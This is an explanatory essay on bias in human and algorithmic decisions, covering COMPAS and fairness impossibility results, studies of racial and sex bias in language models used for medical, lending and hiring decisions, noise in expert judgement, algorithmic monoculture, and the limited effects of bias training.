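The best-known dispute about a biased algorithm was mostly about how to measure bias. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using a questionnaire that covers matters such as previous arrests, employment and drug use, but not race. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low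 risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same for Black and white defendants. Among those ProPublica counted as high risk, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had their figures right, but ProPublica measured how many of the people who didn't reoffend had been labelled high risk, while Northpointe measured how many of the people labelled high risk reoffended.

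In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova shows why these two measures had to disagree. They are connected by an identity that holds for any method of sorting people into high and low risk:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend who were labelled high risk.
- *p* is the base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends.
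- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend who were labelled low risk.

An example with counts of people makes the identity easier to follow. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of reoffending of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 70% of the people labelled high risk reoffend (PPV = 0.7), and the tool misses 30% of those who reoffend (FNR = 0.3).

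| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 150 | 60 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be labelled dangerous as one in the second, even though the label is equally reliable in both groups. More people in the first group are flagged, so more are flagged by mistake. The group also has fewer harmless people, so those mistakes affect a larger share of them.

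In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates and the other figures from Broward County, the identity gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica found. Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates only by making the label less reliable for one group or missing more of that group's reoffenders.

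Human predictions show a similar racial gap. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people online to predict whether 1,000 Broward County defendants would reoffend, using short descriptions that did not mention race. The participants' pooled judgements were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the participants wrongly expected 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants to do so. For COMPAS the figures were 40% and 25%. The participants were not judges and had never met the defendants, so the study is weak evidence about courtrooms. But it shows that replacing COMPAS with human judgement would not by itself equalise the errors between races.

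### Why no score can satisfy everyone

Scores don't escape the problem that affects high-risk and low-risk labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
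- **Balance for the negative class.** People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem says that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The proof is short. If a group's scores are calibrated, its average score equals its base rate *p*. If *y* is the average score of those who reoffend and *x* the average score of those who don't, then

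*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*

This means that *x* = 1 − *y* when the base rate is 50%, and *x* = (1 − *y*)/4 when it is 20%. The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, which is possible only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. Everyone who reoffends must then have a score of 100%, and everyone else a score of 0%. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires almost equal base rates or almost perfect predictions.

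The theorem applies to any scores, whether judges or software produce them. It also affects how to read the bail results. Arnold and colleagues measure the treatment of people with the same outcome, which is close to the balance conditions, and they estimate different base rates of misconduct for the two races. A calibrated but imperfect model must therefore show some gap by their measure. Their corrected model removes the gap, but they acknowledge that the result will still be biased by at least one other definition. Comparing judges with algorithms is still informative because the judges faced the same base rates, but aiming for a gap of zero favors one definition of bias over others.

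### Are unequal error rates unfair?

One response is to give up some of the conditions. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven proposed measures and argues that only calibration within groups might be a requirement of fairness. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. They are then assigned at random to two rooms. An algorithm reads each label, uses it as the person's score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms and couldn't make better use of the evidence, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet its results can look like this:

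| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that were right | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, but the error rates differ because the coins in room B are closer to 50-50, which makes them harder to predict. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates don't make an algorithm unfair, though they may be evidence that something else is wrong with it. If the consequences are unjust, the best remedy may be to change the conditions that made the groups different, or how courts use the scores, rather than the algorithm.

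He admits that race is not like a room, because people end up in rooms by chance, whereas race affects how others treat them and what their records contain. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) presents a reply by Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, who argue that the label on a coin describes that coin alone, while most algorithms judge a person from data about other people who seem similar. A defendant may therefore have a complaint about being judged this way that a coin's owner would not.

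Hedden's example is a convincing argument against treating any difference in error rates as proof of bias. It gives less support to COMPAS, whose inputs and outcomes come from records of arrests and convictions. These records can overstate one group's offending, so a score can be perfectly calibrated to them and still be wrong about behaviour. A fair comparison should therefore report several measures for both people and machines, and explain which matters most and why.

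### The same patient with a different identity

In medicine, researchers can change a patient's race or sex while keeping the symptoms identical, much as they change names on CVs. In a well-known 1999 study, Kevin Schulman and colleagues showed 720 doctors videos of actors describing chest pain. The doctors recommended a heart catheterisation, a test for blocked arteries, for about 91% of Black men, white men and white women but only 79% of Black women. Some newspapers misread an odds ratio and reported that doctors were 40% less likely to refer Black patients. The actual rates were 85% for Black patients and 91% for white patients, a relative difference of about 7%.

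Tests of language models are much larger. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes one by Omar and colleagues (2025), who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background. Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the clinical details warranted. They recommended advanced scans more often for wealthy patients.

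These patterns may help patients in disadvantaged groups when they bring more urgent attention, but can harm them when they lead to unnecessary invasive procedures. The study used doctors' judgements as a baseline but didn't test how much the same labels would change doctors' answers, so it shows that the models were biased but not whether they were more biased than doctors.

Pain treatment is a more specific test, since minority patients in the United States receive less of it than white patients. Young (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians to 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Varying settings, such as turning reasoning on or off, produced 24 configurations. Answers differed far more between models than between patients. For a white man with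 the same pain, one configuration chose the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

Some of that variation may come from differences in software, providers and the format of the prompts. Still, a patient's treatment could depend more on which model the hospital bought than on the patient's race or sex. A hospital that checks only for racial gaps would miss this. The analyses were exploratory and included no clinicians, so they can't show whether any of the models would be fairer than current practice.

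Bias also varies by task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, recommended pain medication less often for women and transfers more often for uninsured patients. The other two showed different patterns on the same tasks. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) asked OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to invent 36,000 patients with 18 diseases. For most of the diseases, the share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20%, and both models generally included too many Black patients. A medical student who learned from these invented patients would get a distorted idea of who falls ill, though inventing patients is a different task from deciding how to treat them.

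*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) is one of the few studies to give the same altered cases to both clinicians and models. It changed the gender markers, language style or format of patient descriptions, with format changes including AI-written summaries and conversations with an AI agent. Clinicians and models answered the same three questions about what care the patient needed, and the clinicians didn't see the models' answers. Changes in gender and style affected the models more, while changes in format affected the clinicians more. This suggests that the models were less consistent than the clinicians across gender markers. But an answer can change without consistently favouring one gender, so part of the difference may be noise.

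In another experiment, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) showed 50 doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. Before any advice, the doctors' answers were correct 47% of the time for the white man and 63% for the Black woman. After advice from GPT-4, those figures rose to 65% and 80%. The advice improved decisions about both patients but barely changed the gap between them. With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a small bias, but it is encouraging evidence for using a model as an adviser.

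The medical evidence doesn't yet show whether models or doctors are more biased in general. Models clearly respond to facts about patients that should make no difference. Doctors do too, but most of the evidence about them comes from different cases, questions and decades than the evidence about models.

### Who gets a mortgage?

Lenders, like judges, see outcomes only for the people they accept, so studies of lending mostly test whether applicants with the same recorded finances get the same treatment.

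Human loan officers show some racial discrimination. Andrew Hanson and colleagues (2016) emailed mortgage loan officers under names associated with Black or white Americans. Apparently Black clients were less likely to get a reply. The difference was only about 1.8 percentage points, but that was about the same as the effect of a credit score 71 points lower.

Conventional underwriting, in which staff work with rule-based software, shows smaller racial gaps than the raw rejection rates suggest. Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo examined US mortgage applications and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that don't consider race. Credit scores, debts and other recorded risks explained most of the racial difference in denials, leaving a gap of one to two percentage points. Risks missing from the data probably explained some of the remaining gap. But controlling for credit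 scores assumes that they measure risk fairly. If past discrimination has lowered an applicant's score, a study can find that the lender treats applicants equally even though unequal treatment elsewhere still reduces that applicant's chance of getting a loan.

Automation doesn't necessarily remove racial gaps in interest rates. Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2022) studied mortgages that were guaranteed or insured against default, so a borrower's risk could not justify a higher rate. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher interest than comparable borrowers, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. Compared with other lenders, online lenders that relied on algorithms had similar gaps on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, and smaller gaps on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

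More accurate predictions can also benefit groups unequally. Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) compared traditional statistical models of default with machine learning models and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from a switch to machine learning. The machine learning models separated safe borrowers from risky ones more sharply, and in the researchers' simulation this widened the differences in interest rates both within and between groups.

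Language models did worse on equal treatment in a direct test. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2025) took real US mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. GPT-4 Turbo approved white applicants about 8.5% more often than otherwise identical Black applicants. At a low credit score of 640, it approved about 95% of white applicants but fewer than 80% of Black applicants. A Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. Telling the model to avoid bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. Other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also showed racial gaps of different sizes.

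GPT-4 Turbo's gap is several times the one to two points left unexplained in conventional underwriting, so a bank that had replaced its process with that model would probably have widened racial differences. The comparison is inexact because the prompts stated each applicant's race and contained much less financial information than a lender would have. Race may matter more when there is little other information, as in Phelps's formula for statistical discrimination.

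The models in the mortgage study are also old by the standards of late 2026. In hiring, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white candidates, but newer models were neutral or favoured Black ones. The same change may have happened in lending, but the hiring results can't establish that, because the models may associate race with credit risk differently from how they associate it with job performance. To find out, researchers would need to give current models and human underwriters the same complete applications. They could measure equal treatment straight away, but to learn which predicted default better, they would need a lender willing to approve some applicants it would normally reject.

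## What changes when one system decides for very many people?

A prejudiced loan officer can reject only the customers she sees, and a colleague may treat the same people better. If the lender replaces all its officers with one model, every customer faces the same rules, including any bad ones. Supporters of automation value this uniformity because human experts disagree far more than most people realise. Critics worry that rejected customers get no second chance.

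### How much do experts disagree?

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that organisations pay too little attention to noise, which is unwanted variation in judgement. They measure it with a noise audit, which compares the answers professionals give when they judge the same cases separately. An audit can reveal noise even if nobody knows the right answers. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book describes a study in which the average prison sentence was seven years, but two judges chosen at random differed by an average of 3.5 years.

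Insurance underwriters, who set the price of a policy, disagreed about as much. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives how much they expected similar expert judgements to vary, the most common answer was 10%, according to Econlib. In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, Kahneman says that an audit at an insurance company found a variation of 55%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* gives the example of one underwriter who quotes $9,500 and another who quotes $16,700, a difference of 55% of their average. These errors don't cancel out, because the low quote may lose the company money on claims and the high one may send the customer to a competitor. For the same reason, the formula for mean squared error adds variance to squared bias.

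strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains the book's terms for different sources of noise. Level noise comes from differences between people's averages, as when one judge is stricter than another. Pattern noise arises because people react differently to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

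A small example shows how level noise and pattern noise add up.

| | Burglary | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 7 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Second judge | 3 years | 5 years | 4 years |

Each judge's average is one year away from the overall average of five, so level noise has a variance of 1. Relative to his average and the crime's average, the first judge is also a year harsher on burglary and a year more lenient on fraud, while the second judge shows the opposite pattern. This pattern noise also has a variance of 1. The total is 2, which is the average squared difference between each of the four sentences and the average sentence for that crime. A court could reduce level noise by asking its strictest judges to be more lenient, but that wouldn't reduce pattern noise, which the authors think is the largest source of noise in many systems.

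A fixed formula removes all of this variation. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein says that the bail model that outperformed New York judges is less biased than they are and "not at all noisy". The strictest judges were strict with lower-risk defendants as well as the riskiest. With the model's help, they could have jailed the same number of people and made the resulting reduction in crime 75.8% larger, or achieved the same reduction while jailing less than half as many. Sunstein also thinks that judges in general give too much weight to the current charge, which is a bias rather than noise because the judges share the error.

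Sunstein (2022) says in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms don't use mental shortcuts, though he accepts that they can encode discrimination. His claims about shortcuts and noise apply much better to statistical formulas than to language models.

### Are language models consistent?

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on a second run. This may explain some of GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistency in the callback audit. Answers also depend on the form of the question, as Rozado found when models compared CVs instead of rating them one at a time.

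An employer can reduce random variation in a model's scores by running the model several times and averaging the results. If the runs vary independently, averaging four of them halves the typical random error, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that appears in every run, or the effect of a prompt that every run shares.

The choice of model can matter even more, as it did in Young's tests on pain treatment. Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman studied how models decide whom to trust, for example when assessing a loan application. They compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions with the answers of about a thousand people, according to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People*.

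Dover and Lerman varied a person's demographic details and how competent, honest and well-meaning the person seemed. The answers of five language models generally showed more trust in people with these qualities, as human participants' answers did. But the models differed in how they weighted the qualities, and in some cases, especially financial ones, a person's age, religion or gender changed the answer. An organisation that adopts one of these models will make more uniform decisions, but they will depend partly on which model it chose.

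### Why can consistency hurt?

Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. If they all use the same score and the same cut-off, it is 40%. The table also shows the chance when the employers are divided equally among two or five systems that decide independently.

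| Independent systems | All ten employers reject | All ten employers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% |
| 2 | 16% | 36% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |

The average applicant gets four rejections in every row, so an audit that looked only at the rejection rate would miss the difference. What changes is how unevenly the rejections fall. If *n* employers each reject a share *p* of applicants, and any two employers' decisions have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of rejections per applicant has a variance of

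*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

For the ten employers, this is 2.4 if the decisions are independent and 24 if they are identical.

How fair this is depends partly on how accurate the score is. If the 40% couldn't do the job, rejecting them all ten times would be better than deciding at random each time. But any score is sometimes wrong, and when a shared score underrates a good applicant, that person loses all ten jobs. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary rule at one firm may wrong nobody, since applicants can go elsewhere, but the same rule becomes a moral problem when it shuts people out of a large share of opportunities.

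### Four million applications to one vendor

When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical plants that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines this using records from the vendor pymetrics. The records cover about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

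Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Employers probably rejected most of these without reading them, because each position attracted about 2,400 applications.

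Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The Black rate was 90% of the white rate, which passes the four-fifths test for adverse impact. But pooling positions can hide large gaps within each one. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. If it recommended 80% of Black and 60% of white applicants for warehouse work, but 30% of Black and 50% of white applicants for finance, both groups could average 55%.

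Bommasani and colleagues therefore separately tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a gap as adverse impact only if it was also statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
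| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These gaps appeared even though the games didn't reveal applicants' names or backgrounds and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. Gender gaps were much rarer, with adverse impact against women at 1.75% of positions and against men at 0.1%. The racial figures may be too low, because about 60% of applicants didn't state their race. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove an employer broke the law.

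The same people also tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of the applicants who tried four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who tried ten, 4% got none. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the second figure represents about 21 people. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the shares would have been about 3% and 0.02%. These estimates are rough because some positions rejected more people than others, but the researchers allowed for those differences and still found more complete rejections than independent decisions would produce, at every number of applications.

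In a few cases, two employers used exactly the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other. This can't explain much of the pattern because few people applied to both employers. More importantly, pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so playing badly once could affect every application a person made in that period.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the data from Kline, Rose and Walters's audit of large US employers. They grouped CVs that shared a name and other key features, and treated each group as one applicant. If employers had decided independently, 33.3% of these applicants would have got no callback from four applications. The actual figure was 28.9%. With ten applications, the expected figure was 6.4% and the actual figure was 3.2%. Across all numbers of applications, the results were consistent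 with independent decisions.

This comparison shows a difference in how often one rejection predicted another, not that applicants had better odds with ordinary employers. Applicants were about three times as likely to be rejected four times out of four by those employers as by pymetrics, because the employers called back only about a quarter of applications, whereas pymetrics recommended over half. A recommendation is also only the first step towards a callback.

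Even that difference is hard to interpret, because Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary in ability, so independent employers would also tend to reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they couldn't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. A fairer comparison would send the same real applicants to employers that use a shared vendor and to employers that don't.

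The researchers could, however, test whether the unlucky applicants had simply applied to the wrong jobs. They ran 939 people's game results through 495 pymetrics models and found that every person would have received at least 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions connected to their own by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Applicants could therefore usually get past the first stage, but only by applying much more widely.

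The records end in 2022 and cover classifiers trained on game results, not language models. They show that a shared vendor can produce repeated rejection, but not how often current hiring tools do this.

### Would using different models help?

Even if employers buy from different companies, the same applicant may still be rejected repeatedly, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing would produce a match only a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

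Kim and colleagues had 20 models, from five companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, rate 60 real CVs for 30 jobs. In a simulation, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had picked applicants at random and 75% if they had all used the same model. Using different models therefore excluded far fewer people than using one, but still left many without an interview. Some of them may have been poor candidates.

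The results look better for applicants once firms have to fill their vacancies. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of the researchers, had argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. Even if every firm wants the same person, that person can take only one job, so the other firms must move down their lists. In a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, people who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model. The number of applications each person sent also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

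Sharing a model shouldn't leave more people unemployed, since the number of jobs stays the same. But the measure of how much people liked their jobs excludes the applicants who didn't get one. If the same model is still in use when the next vacancies appear, those applicants are likely to be rejected again.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the source of this agreement in training by comparing ten open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, before and after post-training. The models chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied one applicant's apparent race, gender and age. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The models excluded 5.6%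 before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

Most of the increase seems to have come from closer agreement about qualifications, which is what employers want. Measures of how well an applicant's skills, past jobs and degree matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% afterwards. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35. In one model family with published intermediate versions, the age bias grew when developers trained the model on worked examples, the same stage that most improved its judgement of qualifications.

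These models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and they were given short profiles instead of full CVs. The strongest commercial models may behave differently. Still, an older applicant rejected by one of these models would have had little reason to expect a better result from another.

### Does a human reviewer correct the system?

Many organisations leave the final decision to a person. Independent reviewers could catch a model's mistakes and restore some of the variety that a shared system removes, but only if they are willing to disagree with the model.

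Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs with a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without the AI, but with it they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that the bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is encouraging for such a short exercise but leaves most of the bias in place.

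People can also learn a model's bias and apply it in their own judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "sad" 65% of the time.

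The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If people's answers were random except that 53% of them were "sad", the most accurate prediction would be "sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like that, it called every set sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same three-point bias, its bias stayed at three points. Inconsistent human decisions can therefore produce a model much more biased than the people who made them.

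New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before this stage, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block, 61% of their initial answers were "sad". Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no reliable change.

Part of the difference came from what participants believed about their adviser. The table shows how often they changed their answer when the adviser disagreed.

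| Source of the answers | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 33% | 17% |
| People | 32% | 11% |

A similar experiment asked people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going right. An accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, while one that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by about two points. The two algorithms had equally large effects relative to people's starting performance, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less. Glickman and Sharot also showed people pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted white men. Afterwards, participants chose white men more often when asked which of six people in photographs was most likely to be a financial manager. These were quick laboratory judgements, and the researchers didn't test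 how long the effects would last in daily work.

Judges seem more willing to disagree with an algorithm. A 2011 Kentucky law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that judges released slightly more defendants at first but gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright (2019) found that they were more likely to override a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant without money bail if the defendant was Black than if a similar defendant was white. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied another bail system and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness.

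The evidence from employers is mixed too. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which firms found better or less conventional candidates by following an algorithm's recommendations, and another study in which people given such recommendations discriminated more than people without them. Because letting people overrule a system doesn't guarantee better decisions, an employer or court should record when reviewers overrule it, for whom, and whether the results improve. A few judges outperformed the algorithm, which suggests that some reviewers deserve more discretion than others.

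### How should we weigh the total harm?

A small bias can do more harm than a large one if it affects many more decisions. A rough way to compare systems is

total harm ≈ size of the bias × number of decisions × correlation between decisions

The first two terms give the number of opportunities people lose, and the correlation determines how those losses are distributed. The correlation shouldn't be multiplied by them, because independent discrimination would then count as harmless.

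Suppose 200,000 qualified applicants from one group each apply for ten jobs. Human recruiters, deciding independently, reject 2% of these applications because of the applicant's group. A shared model rejects only 1% for that reason, but it rejects the same people for all ten jobs.

| | Independent recruiters | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost to bias | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| People who lose at least one | about 36,600 | 2,000 |
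| People who lose all ten | almost none | 2,000 |

The model halves the number of lost jobs and harms far fewer people, but it may still be worse. Someone who loses one of ten job opportunities will often find work elsewhere, while someone who loses all ten may stay unemployed for a long time. Long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and can make later employers less likely to offer an interview.

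Real recruiters and judges aren't fully independent either. Most of the New York bail judges shared the same racial bias, so most Black defendants would have faced it in another courtroom too. Discrimination by large US employers was more concentrated in certain companies. A shared model is most dangerous in a market like that, because it could spread one company's bias to employers where applicants would otherwise have avoided it. A company can't detect this from its own records, since they don't show who else has rejected its applicants.

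## How far can human bias be corrected?

People will go on making or approving many decisions about jobs, bail and medical care, whatever software they use, so it matters how much they can reduce their bias. A method that reduces one kind of bias may do nothing about another. A recruiter who overrates applicants from famous employers still wants to hire good clerks, so she might welcome a better way to judge them. But if she thinks foreigners are careless, she may see nothing to correct, and a lesson in statistics won't make her want to work with them.

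### Do reductions in prejudice last?

Psychologists can change people's scores on the Implicit Association Test within minutes. *Reducing implicit racial preferences*, a 2014 comparison of 17 short exercises, found that eight of them weakened participants' automatic preference for white people over Black people. The most effective ones linked Black people with good things and white people with bad things. Asking participants to take someone else's perspective did not work, and appeals to equality mostly failed too.

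*Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) then tested whether the changes lasted. The researchers gave over 6,300 students one of the eight successful exercises, instructions for faking the test, or nothing. The students took the test straight away and then again, about two days later on average in the larger of the two experiments. The table shows some of the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference from the control group in standard deviations.

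| Exercise | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining a white attacker and a Black rescuer | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Resolving to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Playing dodgeball with Black teammates against unfair white opponents | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Seeing Black faces with positive words and white faces with negative ones | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Following instructions for faking the test | 1.03 | 0.03 |

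The eight genuine exercises had an average effect of 0.35 at first and about 0.06 later. Students who came back sooner showed no more lasting change than those who came back later, which suggests the effects had faded within about a day. None of the exercises reliably changed students' reported racial preferences. The instructions for faking lowered scores the most, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean less prejudice.

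*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Some of the studies concerned subjects other than prejudice, such as health. Even the most effective types of procedure changed scores on implicit measures by an average of less than 0.3 standard deviations. The procedures generally had trivial effects on behaviour, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour. But only 6.7% of the samples followed people over time, and only 3% used intensive training over several sessions. The evidence against short exercises is therefore much stronger than the evidence against sustained effort.

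Implicit scores may also be the wrong target. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 experiments, most of which measured what people said about a group. The average effect was 0.36, or about eight points on a 0-to-100 scale of warmth towards a group. It was 0.61 in the smallest fifth of studies and 0.19, or about four points, in the largest fifth. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results, so the figure from the larger studies is more believable. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay people rose by about 30 points between 1984 and 2016.

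Organisations often announce diversity training after a scandal, but Paluck and colleagues found only six experiments on it. The two largest had an average effect of 0.07.

Some changes last longer. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) studied canvassers in Miami who spent about ten minutes asking voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to relate it to the experience of transgender people. These voters were still less prejudiced three months later. Salma Mousa (2020) randomly assigned Christian footballers in Iraq to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to be training with Muslims six months after the league ended, but their behaviour towards Muslim strangers changed less, and they were hardly more likely to visit a restaurant in a mostly Muslim city.

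### Does bias training change what police do?

New York's police department gave its patrol officers a one-day course on implicit bias between May 2018 and April 2019. It trained groups of officers in random order, so researchers could compare officers who had taken the course with officers still waiting for it.

New York police officers learned something from training on implicit bias. *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020) reports that 33% of officers surveyed before the course agreed that stereotypes could influence them without their awareness, compared with 55% of those surveyed after it. But in a follow-up survey 2 to 13 months after the training, 42% of officers said they had not tried to apply it in the past month.

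*Implicit Bias Training for Police* (Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, 2024) examined police records for 14,471 officers and found that the training had no statistically significant effect on racial and ethnic disparities in stops, arrests, summonses, frisks, searches or use of force. Many other things affect police work and could hide a small effect, so this doesn't prove that the training did nothing. Implicit bias may also not have been a major cause of the disparities.

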